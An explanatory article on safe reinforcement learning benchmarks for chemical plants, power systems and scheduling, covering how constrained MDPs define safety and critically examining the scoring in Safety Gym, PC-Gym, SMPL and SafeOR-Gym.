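# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks for chemical plants, energy systems and supply chains

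## How safety is defined and scored in reinforcement learning benchmarks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. Researchers have tried it on chemical reactors, power grids and supply chains, where a controller has to pursue its goal while respecting limits such as a maximum temperature, a power line's rating or a minimum stock level. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of training methods that account for these limits. Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks with fixed rules. A trained controller gets one score for how well it did the job and, in some benchmarks, a second score for how often or how far it broke the limits. The second score depends on how the benchmark's designer defined "safe", and at least four definitions are in use.

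### The control loop and the simulator

For example, a controller might regulate a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and cooling water runs through a surrounding jacket. Once a minute, the controller reads the temperature and the concentration of the product (the observation) and sets the flow of cooling water (the action). The vessel warms or cools in response, and the controller receives a number (the reward) that is higher the closer the product is to its specification. One complete run, such as an eight-hour shift, is an episode. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that the total reward rises.

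Early in training, the policy acts almost at random, which nobody would allow in a working plant. In *PC-Gym*, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) list equipment damage, spoiled product and human harm among the consequences of breaking a chemical plant's limits. The amount of training needed is a second obstacle. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) trained simple simulated robots for ten million steps and four-legged ones for a hundred million. At one decision a minute, ten million steps would take about nineteen years on a real reactor. A simulator runs them far faster and without physical danger.

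Every safety score from a simulator rests on the assumption that the real plant behaves in roughly the same way. This is a drawback because, as Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) point out in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, most industrial-scale processes have no precise model.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual way to write the problem down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. In the form that most benchmarks score, it reads:

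**maximise over π: E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d**

Here π is the policy, sₜ is the state of the plant at step t (temperatures, stocks, which machines are running), and aₜ is the action the policy takes in that state. The reward for that step is r(sₜ, aₜ). The cost, c(sₜ, aₜ), is a separate, non-monetary number that is zero while the plant stays within its limits and positive when the plant violates one. Σ sums over all the steps of an episode. E is the expectation, or average over many episodes, which is needed because both the policy and the plant may behave randomly. The cost budget, d, is the highest average cost per episode that still counts as safe. A plant with several limits can have several costs, each with its own budget.

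"Markov" means that the probabilities of the plant's next state are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Theoretical papers multiply the terms at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one, so that later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a safety violation at step 500 counts for less than one per cent of the same violation at the start. Ray and colleagues avoid this in their scoring by adding up costs without a discount.

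### Four meanings of "safe"

The CMDP as written defines safety by the average cost per episode. Suppose the cost in the reactor is the number of degrees above the temperature limit, summed over an episode. A policy with a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the other ninety-nine averages 25, so it counts as safe under a budget of 25.

The best policy in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may have to randomise, as Altman showed. For example, a plant might be run in two ways, a cautious one with a reward of 100 and no cost, and a risky one with a reward of 200 and a cost of 250. If the average cost may not exceed 25, the optimal policy is to run the plant the risky way a tenth of the time, for an average reward of 110. The occasional bad episode is then part of the optimal solution, so a better training method would not remove it.

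Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven ways to write a safety constraint. For industrial benchmarks, these reduce to four types. The first limits the expected cumulative cost. The second limits the probability of a violation at each step separately, for example by requiring the temperature to be within its limit with at least 99% probability at any given minute. The third, a joint limit, applies the probability to the whole episode, so that at least 99% of episodes must pass without a single violation. The fourth and strictest requires the probability of any violation to be zero.

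Four imaginary reactor policies, each running episodes of 100 steps, show how far these come apart.

| Behaviour of the policy | Average cost per episode | Chance of a violation at a given step | Share of episodes with any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 degrees too hot for all 100 steps of one episode in a hundred | 25 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 degrees too hot at one random step of every episode | 25 | 1% | 100% |
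| 25 degrees too hot with a 1% chance at each step, independently | 25 | 1% | 63% |
| A quarter of a degree too hot at every step | 25 | 100% | 100% |

All four rows meet a budget of 25. The top three meet a limit of 1% per step, only the top one meets a joint limit of 1%, and none meets the requirement of no violations. But the top row is also the most likely of the four to end in an accident, because the vessel overheats badly for an entire run. A joint limit doesn't reflect this danger because it restricts only how many episodes have violations, regardless of their severity.

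The definitions are connected because the probability of at least one violation in an episode is never larger than the expected number of steps in violation. With 24 hourly steps and a 1% risk at each, the risk over the day is at most 24% (and about 21% if the hours are independent). To keep the daily risk under 1%, engineers can limit the risk in each hour to a twenty-fourth of that, about 0.04%. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) uses a similar split to replace one joint limit on several constraints with a separate limit on each. This approach is conservative, and it can be much too strict when violations come in clusters. If the cost is one for each unsafe step, a budget of 25 doesn't limit the probability of a violation, because the inequality only caps that probability at 25 and no probability exceeds one. Only a budget below one limits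 the share of episodes that can contain a violation.

Measured results also show that average cost and the share of episodes without violations can diverge. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals among hazards and recorded both measures. On one task, its own method averaged a cost of 18, below the customary budget of 25, but only 68% of its episodes had no violations. An older method on a different task also averaged 18, with no violations in 81% of episodes.

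The appropriate definition of safety depends on the consequences of a violation. Wagner and colleagues accept budgets for wear or battery use, where harm increases gradually, but reject them where any violation is catastrophic. Kushwaha and colleagues treat pressure limits in chemical plants as the second kind, since exceeding one even once may cause an explosion. Petsagkourakis and colleagues also consider constraints met only in expectation inadequate for chemical plants because, "very loosely speaking", they are violated half the time. That is true of a limit on average temperature, where cool runs offset hot ones, but less true of a cost that cannot go below zero. If the budget for such a cost is zero, nothing can offset a violation, so the constraint on the average is equivalent to the strictest definition.

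If process disturbances have no upper bound, as the batch-control paper assumes, no controller can be guaranteed never to violate a constraint, so the strictest possible requirement is a small permitted probability of violation. To test whether a controller meets it, Petsagkourakis and colleagues simulate many episodes, count those without violations and compute a statistical lower bound on the true proportion. By the same kind of calculation, ten test episodes without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in one episode out of four. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 episodes, all without violations.

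### Three ways to encode a limit

A simulator also has to do something when a limit breaks, and designers have three options.

A benchmark can end the episode when the agent violates a safety limit. This resembles an emergency shutdown and is simple to program, but the score then doesn't reflect what would have happened next, whether a quick recovery or a fire. It can also give the agent an incentive to violate limits. Suppose the reward in a power-system task is the negative of operating cost, which is 100 an hour. A policy that completes a 24-hour episode scores −2,400, while a policy that breaks a limit in the first hour scores higher, at −100. Designers can correct this with a large deduction at the moment of failure, but they then have to choose its size.

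The second option is to deduct a penalty from the reward for each violation. Training then needs only one number, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method will work. However, profit and violations cannot be separated in the final score. A profit of 1,000 with ten violations penalised at 20 each scores 800, the same as a profit of 800 with no violations. Ray and colleagues also observe that nobody can calculate in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and that the policy learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

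The third option is to report the cost separately, as in the CMDP. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeOR-Gym*, a suite of nine industrial planning and control tasks from Purdue University and ExxonMobil. They found that two earlier suites, OR-Gym and SustainGym, handled constraint violations only by ending episodes early or applying penalties. In SafeOR-Gym's plant-scheduling task, the episode runs to its end even if the policy violates constraints.

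A separate cost keeps safety apart from profit, but it can still combine different kinds of problem. In the plant-scheduling task, the cost adds together the number of stock limits broken, the number of jobs started on equipment that was not free, and a penalty for action repair, in which the simulator replaces an impossible action with a feasible one. A cost of 25 could therefore mean overfull tanks or a series of impossible actions that never took effect. The designer also decides what counts towards the cost. In the suite's power-station task, failing to meet electricity demand lowers the reward but does not add to the cost, so a policy could leave customers without power and still have a cost of zero.

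Ray and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, that a badly written cost function will still produce an unsafe policy, so constraints only move the problem. They answer that a rule about what not to do tends to still apply when the task changes, whereas a reward designed for one task is little guide to the next. That seems right for a plant, where a vessel's pressure limit stays the same whatever product is in it, but it does not help with a hazard that nobody thought to include.

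### From Safety Gym to industrial tasks

Before 2019, papers on safe exploration used different environments and scoring, which made their results hard to compare. In November of that year, Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published Safety Gym and argued that the field should standardise on constraints. It has 18 tasks in which one of three robots must reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering marked hazards or touching obstacles. The layout changes at random every episode, so a policy cannot memorise a route. By default, each unsafe step has a cost of one. Episodes in the published experiments last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a safe policy may be in violation for 2.5% of the time on average. This rule caps an episode's cost at 1,000, but a policy can still meet the average budget if it spends one episode in forty entirely in violation and has no violations in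 the rest.

They recommended reporting the final policy's reward and cost, and the average cost per step over the whole of training. This average measures how much harm learning would do outside a simulator. Wagner and colleagues left it out because they assumed that training takes place where violations do no damage.

OpenAI never updated the algorithm library it released with Safety Gym, and the physics interface beneath the tasks lost support after 2021. A group at Peking University replaced both in 2023. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gathered dozens of safe reinforcement learning algorithms behind a common interface. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the tasks on current software and added new robots, speed limits, camera input and tasks for several agents at once. Safety Gym's scoring conventions are still in use. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues,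 2026) moved similar tasks onto graphics processors and trained up to 200 times faster, but kept the expected cumulative cost and the budget of 25. SafeOR-Gym connects its industrial tasks to OmniSafe and also uses a budget of 25, although a cost of 25 in a chemical plant is not physically comparable to 25 unsafe robot steps.

Robots were a natural place to start, because physics engines for moving bodies already existed and everyone understands a collision. But the difficulties of running a plant are mostly absent from them. A robot in Safety Gym chooses continuous motor commands, and a slightly different command usually leads to a slightly different position. Ramanujam and colleagues point to three features of industrial problems that behave otherwise:

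- **Scheduling.** A batch started now occupies its equipment for hours, so a decision can cause a violation many steps later, when the policy can no longer undo it.
- **Material balances.** A plant cannot use an intermediate that it has not yet made, and every unit that one task consumes is unavailable to the others.
- **On/off decisions.** A generator is either running or not, and once started it may have to stay on for a minimum time. If the smallest permitted batch is 50 tonnes, a request for 49 produces nothing at all.

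With such features, a tiny change in the action can make a feasible plan infeasible, which is awkward for training methods that work by small adjustments. An industrial controller also often has no idle state to fall back on, since a power system that does nothing leaves its customers without electricity. A robot that hardly moves, by contrast, breaks few rules, and some of the constrained methods in Ray and colleagues' tests ended up close to that. With the four-legged robot, one of them kept almost within its safety budget but earned roughly no reward.

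### Families of training method

The algorithms in these benchmarks fall into families that differ in how they enforce the constraint and what data they learn from. Several algorithms belong to two families.

**Lagrangian methods** multiply the cost by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from the reward. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ by the difference between the measured cost and the budget, multiplied by a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, a budget of 25 and a measured cost of 125, λ rises by 1; if the cost then drops to 5, λ falls by 0.2. This removes the need to guess a fixed penalty, but λ lags behind the policy, and the two can swing back and forth. One variant damps the swings by adjusting λ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which is standard in industrial control. If the budget is zero, λ can never decrease, as Wagner and colleagues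 note, and the outcome then depends heavily on λ's starting value.

**Trust-region methods** limit how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one update, because reward and cost estimates from the current policy become unreliable for a very different one. Within that limit, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for the policy with the highest reward whose estimated cost meets the budget. If it finds none, it takes the step that lowers cost the most. The estimates are approximate, and their errors accumulated on Safety Gym. Averaged over the 18 tasks, CPO earned 78% of the reward of a policy trained without constraints, but exceeded the cost budget by 59% as much as that policy did. TRPO-Lagrangian, a trust-region method with a Lagrangian weight, exceeded the budget by only 2% as much as the unconstrained policy, but earned 33% of its reward.

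**Penalty-based methods** also deduct violations from the objective, but their penalty coefficient does not rise and fall with the measured cost. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), the main example in these benchmarks, raises the coefficient towards a fixed ceiling during training. This is simple and takes little compute, but if the ceiling is too low for a task, the method has no other way to bring the cost down to the budget.

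**Replay-based methods** store past steps in a memory and train on them repeatedly, whereas most trust-region methods collect fresh episodes for each update and then discard them. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) are replay-based, and their safe versions add a Lagrangian weight. Reusing steps saves simulator time, which matters when each step takes a lot of computation. However, the stored steps come from earlier versions of the policy, and Ramanujam and colleagues suspect that this distorts the estimate of cost, so the algorithm may be adjusting its weight to violations that the current policy no longer commits, or missing new ones.

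## A stirred-tank reactor with a temperature limit: PC-Gym

Liquid flows into and out of a continuous stirred-tank reactor at the same steady rate. A stirrer keeps the contents uniform, so the outgoing liquid has the same temperature and composition as the liquid inside. Bloor and colleagues included one of these reactors in PC-Gym, their open-source library of simulated chemical processes. In this reactor, a raw material A turns into a product B and gives off heat, and water in a coiled tube carries heat away. The controller sets only the temperature of this water, between 295 and 302 K (about 22 to 29 °C). It must keep the concentration of A at a target that changes twice per episode. An episode lasts 25 simulated minutes and has 60 steps, so the controller acts every 25 seconds.

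### Two equations and one control

The model tracks two quantities, the concentration of A (C) and the temperature of the liquid (T):

**dC/dt = (q/V)(C₀ − C) − v**

**dT/dt = (q/V)(T₀ − T) + h·v + u·(W − T)**

**where v = k·C·exp(−E/RT)**

The first term of each equation describes the flow. Fresh feed has concentration C₀ and temperature T₀, and q/V is the fraction of the vessel's contents that it replaces each minute. The reaction rate, v, is the amount of A that reacts per minute in each unit of volume. The reaction lowers the concentration and raises the temperature, and h is the number of degrees of warming per unit of A. The last term describes cooling by water at temperature W, which the controller sets, and u measures how readily heat passes from the liquid to the water.

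The reactor is hard to control because the reaction rate v rises steeply with the temperature T, which appears inside an exponential. In the formula for v, E is the activation energy (the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react), R is the gas constant and k is a constant of the reaction. For this textbook reactor, E/R is usually 8,750 K, so warming from 325 to 335 K more than doubles the rate. A faster reaction releases more heat, which warms the reactor and speeds up the reaction further. Heat loss to the water grows only in proportion to the temperature difference, so the reaction can release heat faster than the water removes it.

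The usual values of the other constants are q/V = 1 per minute, C₀ = 1, T₀ = 350 K, k = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per minute, h = 209 K and u = 2.09 per minute. With these values, the equations give a steady reactor temperature of 321.7 K, with water at 298.2 K, when C is held at 0.90, and 327.3 K, with water at 301.4 K, when C is held at 0.85. One extra kelvin in the water eventually warms the reactor by 1.4 K near the first target and by 2.3 K near the second, so a controller tuned for one target will over- or under-react at the other. Once the water is warmer than about 303 K, the reactor no longer settles at a moderate temperature and heats up by tens of kelvins as most of the remaining A reacts. The controller's upper limit of 302 K is about one kelvin below this point.

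The controller also has only one control input, so it cannot choose the concentration and the temperature independently. A limit on temperature therefore restricts which concentrations it can reach and how fast it can move between them.

### The oracle and the optimality gap

The reward at each step is the negative squared distance between C and its target, after scaling to the variable's range. A reward of −0.02 is hard to interpret by itself, so Bloor and colleagues compare each policy with an oracle. The oracle is a form of model predictive control (MPC), the standard industrial method. At each step, it uses a model of the reactor to find the best sequence of water temperatures for the next 17 steps, or about seven minutes. It applies the first temperature, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

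The optimality gap is the oracle's total reward minus the policy's. If the oracle scores −0.10 and the policy −0.12, the gap is 0.02.

The oracle has the exact equations and the true state of the reactor. It is also given the values of every random disturbance in advance, so it can start cooling before a hot feed arrives. An MPC controller in a real plant has an approximate model, noisy measurements and at best a forecast of the feed. Part of the gap between the policy and the oracle may therefore come from information that no real controller could have. A small gap leaves little room for improvement, but a large one doesn't show that an ordinary MPC controller would have done better than the policy. Bloor and colleagues did not test an MPC controller with an imperfect model.

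The oracle is also not a proven optimum, because it plans only a limited time ahead and needs tuning. Poor tuning will make the policies look better than they are. The pc-gym user guide, *Policy Evaluation*, warns that the result can be sensitive to the length of the plan and to a penalty on control changes that is not in the policy's reward. Bloor and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their main experiments, so the oracle and the policies had the same objective there.

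PC-Gym reports results for three algorithms, each trained with default settings for 50,000 steps, which is about 830 episodes, or two weeks of operation in a real reactor. SAC and DDPG are the replay-based methods. The third, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learns only from fresh episodes and limits how far each update can move the policy. On the reactor, all three came close to the oracle, with gaps of 0.008 for DDPG, 0.014 for SAC and 0.016 for PPO.

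Results varied more on the other three processes. On a five-stage extraction column, SAC had a gap of 0.002 and PPO one of 0.474. The smallest gap was 0.211 (PPO) on a crystalliser and 0.579 (SAC) on a system of four connected water tanks. No algorithm was best on every process. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as that between SAC and PPO on the reactor, could disappear or reverse in a second run.

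### Adding the temperature band

For the safety experiment, Bloor and colleagues required the reactor to stay between 321 and 327 K. The reactor settles within almost the same temperature range for targets between 0.85 and 0.90, so the limits leave little room for overshoot when the target changes.

The library supports two of the usual ways to encode a limit. A user can end the episode at the first violation or deduct a penalty from the reward, and pc-gym's *Constraints* guide shows a switch for each. The simulator also returns the violation information at every step, so a user could build a separate cost from it. Bloor and colleagues used a penalty:

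**penalised reward = reward − λ × (kelvins above 327 + kelvins below 321)**

Only one of the two terms in brackets can be above zero at any time. PC-Gym sets the weight λ to 1 "to equally weight constraint satisfaction and setpoint tracking", but whether the two are weighted equally depends on the units. The reward uses scaled concentrations, and with the range in the paper's example code (0.7 to 1), missing the target by 0.01 lowers the reward by about 0.001 per step. If the excess temperature is in kelvins, as written here, exceeding the limit by one kelvin for one step lowers the reward as much as 900 steps with that tracking error. If the simulator scales temperature in the same way as concentration, it lowers the reward only as much as 18 such steps. A weight of 1 could therefore penalise violations severely or fairly mildly, and a user who copies it to another process may get a very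 different balance.

The form of the reward affects how well a policy learns even without a temperature limit. Bloor and colleagues separately trained three DDPG policies on the same tracking task for 15,000 steps each. The policy rewarded only when it was very close to the target had trouble learning at first, and once it was within the threshold, getting closer earned no extra reward. The policy trained on squared error learned slowly near the target, where squaring makes small errors even smaller. The one trained on absolute error tracked the target well.

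In the safety experiment, Bloor and colleagues trained one DDPG policy with the penalty and one without it, and ran each 50 times. The policy without the penalty overshot the band when the target changed, while the one with it learned to stay inside. The reported "empirical violation probability" was 0.0727 without the penalty, 0.0003 with it and 0 for the oracle. The penalised policy's optimality gap was 0.016. They conclude that this policy was more cautious than necessary and could have tracked the target more closely without leaving the band.

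### What the figure of 0.0003 counts

The paper uses the joint definition of safety. It defines the violation probability as the fraction of runs in which the temperature leaves the band at least once.

However, the reported figures do not fit this formula. An average over 50 runs must be a multiple of 1/50, or 0.02, and neither 0.0003 nor 0.0727 is. Getting 0.0003 by counting episodes would take about 2,900 runs or more.

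Both figures are consistent with the fraction of individual time steps that were unsafe. Fifty runs of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, so one unsafe step gives 0.00033 and 218 unsafe steps give 0.0727.

| Policy | Reported figure | Unsafe steps out of 3,000 | Share of the 50 runs with a violation, if the figure counts steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG without penalty | 0.0727 | 218 | Between 8% and 100% |
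| DDPG with penalty | 0.0003 | 1 | 2% |
| Oracle | 0.0000 | 0 | 0% |

This is an inference, and the match with 3,000 is weaker evidence for it than the mismatch with 1/50, because nearly a third of all four-decimal figures are within rounding of some multiple of 1/3,000. An evaluation on several thousand episodes could also explain the figures, but the only number of repetitions the paper gives for this experiment is 50. The fourth version of the paper has the same formula and figures. The software documentation doesn't resolve this either. The evaluation class on pc-gym's *Policy Evaluation* reference page returns constraint information for each run, but the page lists no function that turns it into a probability.

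If the figures do count steps, the penalised policy violated the limit in one run out of 50, and its violation probability under the paper's own definition is 0.02, about sixty times the reported value. An eight-hour shift is as long as 19 of these runs. With a 2% chance of a violation in each, independently, about a third of shifts would include one. With a chance of 0.03%, it would be about one shift in 170. (One event in 50 runs is too few for a precise estimate in any case.)

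The correction for the policy without the penalty could be even larger. Its 218 unsafe steps must have come from at least four of the 50 runs, which gives the lower bound of 8%. But the runs differed only in measurement noise, and the policy overshot when the target changed, which happens at the same times in every run. Most or all of the runs therefore probably had a few unsafe steps each, which would put the true probability per episode close to one.

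The penalty helped under either way of counting, since unsafe steps fell from about 218 to about one. But neither method accounts for the size of a violation, so a step at 327.1 K counts as much as one at 340 K.

### A feed hotter than any in training

Bloor and colleagues also tested whether a policy could hold the reactor at 340 K while the feed temperature varied. The feed was at 350 K for the first 20 steps, changed to a random value between 330 and 370 K for about the next 20, and then returned to 350 K. They trained one SAC and one DDPG policy for 50,000 steps each.

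This is harder than tracking the concentration. With the usual constants, the reactor does not stay at 340 K by itself. If the water temperature is fixed, a slight rise in the reactor's temperature leads to a further rise, so the policy has to keep adjusting the water temperature. Both policies missed the target by a clear margin throughout, even on disturbances from the training range, while the oracle had almost no error.

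On ten disturbances from the training range, the mean optimality gap was 76.58 for SAC and 138.97 for DDPG. SAC changed the water temperature more aggressively than DDPG and rejected the disturbance better. These gaps are evidently on a different scale from those of around 0.01 in the tracking experiment, so the two sets cannot be compared.

The researchers then raised the feed to 375 K, 5 K above the top of the training range. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it is later used in. SAC over-corrected and caused a large spike in reactor temperature. Its gap rose to 525.08, while DDPG's rose to 408.3, reversing their ranking from the first test.

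Some of this deterioration would have happened even inside the training range. The reward falls with the square of the error, and the square of a 25 K step is 4.7 times the average square of the training steps. If errors grew in proportion to the disturbance, both gaps would have grown by a factor of about 4.7, but SAC's grew by a factor of 6.9 and DDPG's by 2.9. Bloor and colleagues do not report a test at 370 K, the edge of the training range, which would have helped to separate the effect of a large disturbance from the effect of an unfamiliar one.

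The training episodes may also have varied little. The code printed in the paper draws the random feed temperature once, when it defines the settings. Unless the environment was rebuilt for each episode, every training episode had the same disturbance, and nearly all the test disturbances were new to the policies.

The experiment tested one policy per algorithm and only one disturbance outside the range. It shows that a ranking can reverse, but it is weak evidence that DDPG is generally more robust than SAC. It also had no temperature limit, so SAC's spike lowered its reward only as a tracking error, and there was no record of whether it would have tripped an alarm or damaged the vessel. The safety experiment had no disturbances apart from measurement noise. PC-Gym's published results therefore do not show how often a policy that has learned to respect a limit breaks it when conditions change,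 which is what a plant operator would most want to know.

### How SMPL treats unsafe states

In 2022, two years before PC-Gym, Zhang, Wang and colleagues released *SMPL*, a suite of five manufacturing simulators. Four model the production of beer, penicillin, monoclonal antibodies and the drug atropine. The fifth is a stirred-tank reactor with almost the same equations as PC-Gym's, but it also tracks the liquid level and lets the controller set the outflow.

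SMPL ends the run when an action or measurement leaves its allowed range, marks the run as failed and assigns a large negative reward (−1,000 for the reactor). Zhang and colleagues set this reward at or below the worst possible step reward multiplied by the maximum number of steps, so a policy cannot gain by failing early.

SMPL's allowed ranges are very wide, however. In the *ReactorEnv* documentation, the default temperature range runs from zero to 100, evidently in degrees Celsius, compared with a band of six kelvins in PC-Gym's experiment. The limits are there partly to protect the simulator. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the equations are approximations that become unreliable outside a certain range, and learning algorithms tended to exploit the simulators. A high reward earned where the equations no longer hold is not evidence that a policy would work in the plant. But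 a policy can stay within these ranges and still run the reactor at a temperature that no operator would accept. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not fully consider limits on the state, and give the example of a controller that may not be allowed to change its action abruptly.

SMPL also has no separate safety score. Zhang and colleagues write that a successful controller should be "first and foremost safe", but they rank the algorithms by average reward and use its standard deviation to measure consistency. Three algorithms that learned by trial and error on the reactor averaged exactly −1,000 with a standard deviation of zero, so they failed every time. But PPO averaged −32 with a standard deviation of 181, which could reflect occasional failures, poor control or both.

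Even the expert controller's safety is hard to judge from the scores. Zhang and colleagues recorded 125,000 reactor runs under an MPC controller as training data, with a mean reward of −3.75 and a standard deviation of 60.4. A reward of −1,000 at about one step in 270, and near zero at the rest, would produce both numbers. Since runs last at most 100 steps, this would mean that roughly three in ten ended in failure. This rate is only inferred from the reward statistics, because no count of failed runs is reported.

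Some of the algorithms learned only from the recorded runs, without controlling the simulator during training, and the best of them slightly outperformed the MPC controller on the reactor. All seven that learned by trial and error did much worse after two million steps each. A plant already has records of its own operation, and a policy can learn from them without trying anything dangerous. But the records contain little about states that the existing controller avoided, so they are a poor guide to what happens there.

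### Benchmarks since PC-Gym

PC-Gym has had few successors in the minute-by-minute control of chemical processes. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) lists three suites for the field: PC-Gym, OR-Gym and SafeOR-Gym. Only SafeOR-Gym is newer than PC-Gym, and it mostly covers planning and scheduling, where decisions are hours or days apart.

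The newer suites have moved away from penalties. SafeOR-Gym reports a separate cost, and *reward cost split*, a guide to the power-grid benchmark PowerZooJax, instructs users to keep safety out of the reward. But such a cost is usually tested by its average over episodes, and the 2025 survey considers limits that hold only on average "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". PC-Gym's formula checks whether each run had any violation, which is closer to what a reactor needs, although PC-Gym's published figures probably measure something else.

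## Scheduling a batch chemical plant: SafeOR-Gym

Many chemical plants make products in batches. Operators load a vessel, run the process, empty it and start again, often with a different product. Someone has to decide which batch to start, when to start it and how large to make it, so that orders go out on time and no tank overflows or runs empty. Each batch ties up material and equipment for hours, whereas a stirred-tank controller can correct a poor water temperature 25 seconds later.

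Ramanujam and colleagues released SafeOR-Gym in June 2025 and published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. "OR" stands for operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. Two of the suite's nine tasks are versions of this scheduling problem. The other seven are blending liquids, scheduling power stations, planning new generators and power lines, running batteries on a grid, managing stock in a supply chain, maintaining compressors, and planning the output of an air-separation plant.

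Ramanujam and colleagues also saw gaps in existing industrial suites. They describe much of the older OR-Gym as toy problems, such as packing a knapsack, where a simple rule of thumb often comes close to the best answer without breaking any constraint. PC-Gym has realistic chemistry but no on/off decisions.

### Data files and the solver

Each environment's code contains the rules of the problem, for example that a task uses up its inputs and occupies its equipment until it finishes. A separate plain-text JSON file lists the plant's materials, tasks, batch sizes, tank limits, prices and orders. Users can test an algorithm on a different plant by editing this file. They can also adjust the weights in the cost formula, so costs from two plants are comparable only if the weights match.

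Ramanujam and colleagues also solved the same problems directly with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, to find the highest possible reward with every constraint enforced. This result serves as the oracle and, unlike the result from PC-Gym's MPC controller, is a proven optimum. The comparison is also fairer because the policy in the scheduling tasks observes the demand for every remaining period, so the solver has no extra information about future orders.

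### Materials and equipment as resources

The main scheduling environment describes the plant as a resource-task network, an approach Ramanujam and colleagues take from 1994 work by Constantinos Pantelides. A task is a processing step, such as a reaction. A resource is anything a task uses or produces, including equipment. A free reactor counts as a stock of one, which drops to zero when a batch starts and returns to one when the batch finishes, so the same bookkeeping works for tanks and machines.

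For example, an imaginary plant has two tasks. Each tonne of input gives a tonne of output, and the tank for the intermediate, B, holds at most 50 tonnes.

| Task | Input | Output | Equipment | Duration | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Raw material A | Intermediate B | Reactor | 3 hours | 20–60 tonnes |
| Purification | Intermediate B | Product P | Column | 1 hour | 20–50 tonnes |

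At each step, the policy observes the stock of every resource, the outputs of unfinished batches and when they will arrive, and the remaining demand. Its action is one number between −1 and 1 for each task.

### One hour in the simulated plant

Suppose the tank holds 30 tonnes of B and the column is free. The reactor is finishing a 60-tonne batch that will arrive this hour. The policy outputs 0.2 for purification and −1, the lowest possible value, for the reaction. The simulator then works through six stages:

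1. It scales each number to a batch size, with −1 as the smallest batch and 1 as the largest. The policy has therefore requested 38 tonnes of purification and 20 tonnes of reaction.
2. It repairs the requests. Only 30 tonnes of B are available, so it cuts the purification batch to 30. (With less than 20 tonnes available, it would have cut the batch to zero.) The reactor is busy, so the reaction batch becomes zero.
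3. It removes the inputs. The purification takes all 30 tonnes of B and occupies the column.
4. It delivers the outputs that are due. The 60 tonnes of B arrive and the reactor becomes free. The 30 tonnes of product from the new purification batch go on the list of pending outputs.
5. It clips the stocks to their limits. The tank for B holds only 50 tonnes, so the simulator sets the stock to 50 and the other 10 tonnes disappear.
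6. It calculates the cost and the reward. The reward is the revenue from product sold, minus the expense of utilities and raw materials and a penalty of one and a half times the price for each unit of unmet demand.

### The four parts of the cost

The cost for the hour is:

**cost = L + H + E + λ·R**

L is the number of intermediates and products below their minimum stock. L excludes raw materials because the plant buys more when they run short, and the reward includes that cost. H is the number of resources above their maximum stock. E is the number of times a task runs on unavailable equipment. R is the total difference between the batches requested and the batches run, and λ is its weight.

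In the example, nothing was below its minimum, so L = 0. The tank for B was overfull before clipping, so H = 1. No task ran on busy equipment, so E = 0. The simulator cut the purification by 8 tonnes and the reaction by 20, so R = 28. With a weight of 0.1 on R, the cost is 1 + 2.8 = 3.8. Thirty such hours would have a cost of 114, more than four times the budget of 25.

About three quarters of this cost comes from requests that the simulator never carried out. Only the overfull tank actually occurred in the plant, and it would have counted the same if the excess had been ten kilograms instead of ten tonnes. R does measure size, but its value depends on the units. If the data file gave batches in kilograms, R would be 28,000 and the cost for the same hour would be 2,801 unless the user also changed λ.

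The stocks in L and H must be those from before clipping, because clipping brings every stock within its limits and both terms would then always be zero. The formulas in SafeOR-Gym use the same symbol for stocks before and after clipping, but Ramanujam and colleagues state that violations found at the clipping stage contribute to the cost.

### Equipment conflicts the formula may miss

The equipment term, E, has a similar problem, which the text does not resolve. The formula counts a task if its repaired batch is above zero while its equipment is unavailable, but the repair has already set every batch on busy equipment to zero. E can therefore never be positive as long as the stock of each piece of equipment is either zero or one. In the example, the policy requested a reaction in a busy reactor, which added 20 tonnes to R and nothing to E.

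The software may work differently from the printed equations. Ramanujam and colleagues plot equipment violations during training and describe them as infrequent, with slightly higher rates for two of the algorithms, so the count was apparently sometimes above zero. The code may check the requested batch instead of the repaired one. The equations are evidently simplified in other ways too, since taken literally they would subtract a 30-tonne batch from a stock of one column, leaving minus 29 columns.

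The repair can also miss conflicts between tasks that claim the same equipment in the same hour, because it checks each task separately against the stock at the start of the hour. If two reactions both need the one free reactor, both pass. E stays at zero because the reactor was available when the hour began, and L does not cover equipment. The simulated plant then runs two reactions in one vessel for three hours. The conflict might still show up when the batches finish. If each returns a reactor, the plant briefly has two, which is above the maximum of one, and H increases by one.

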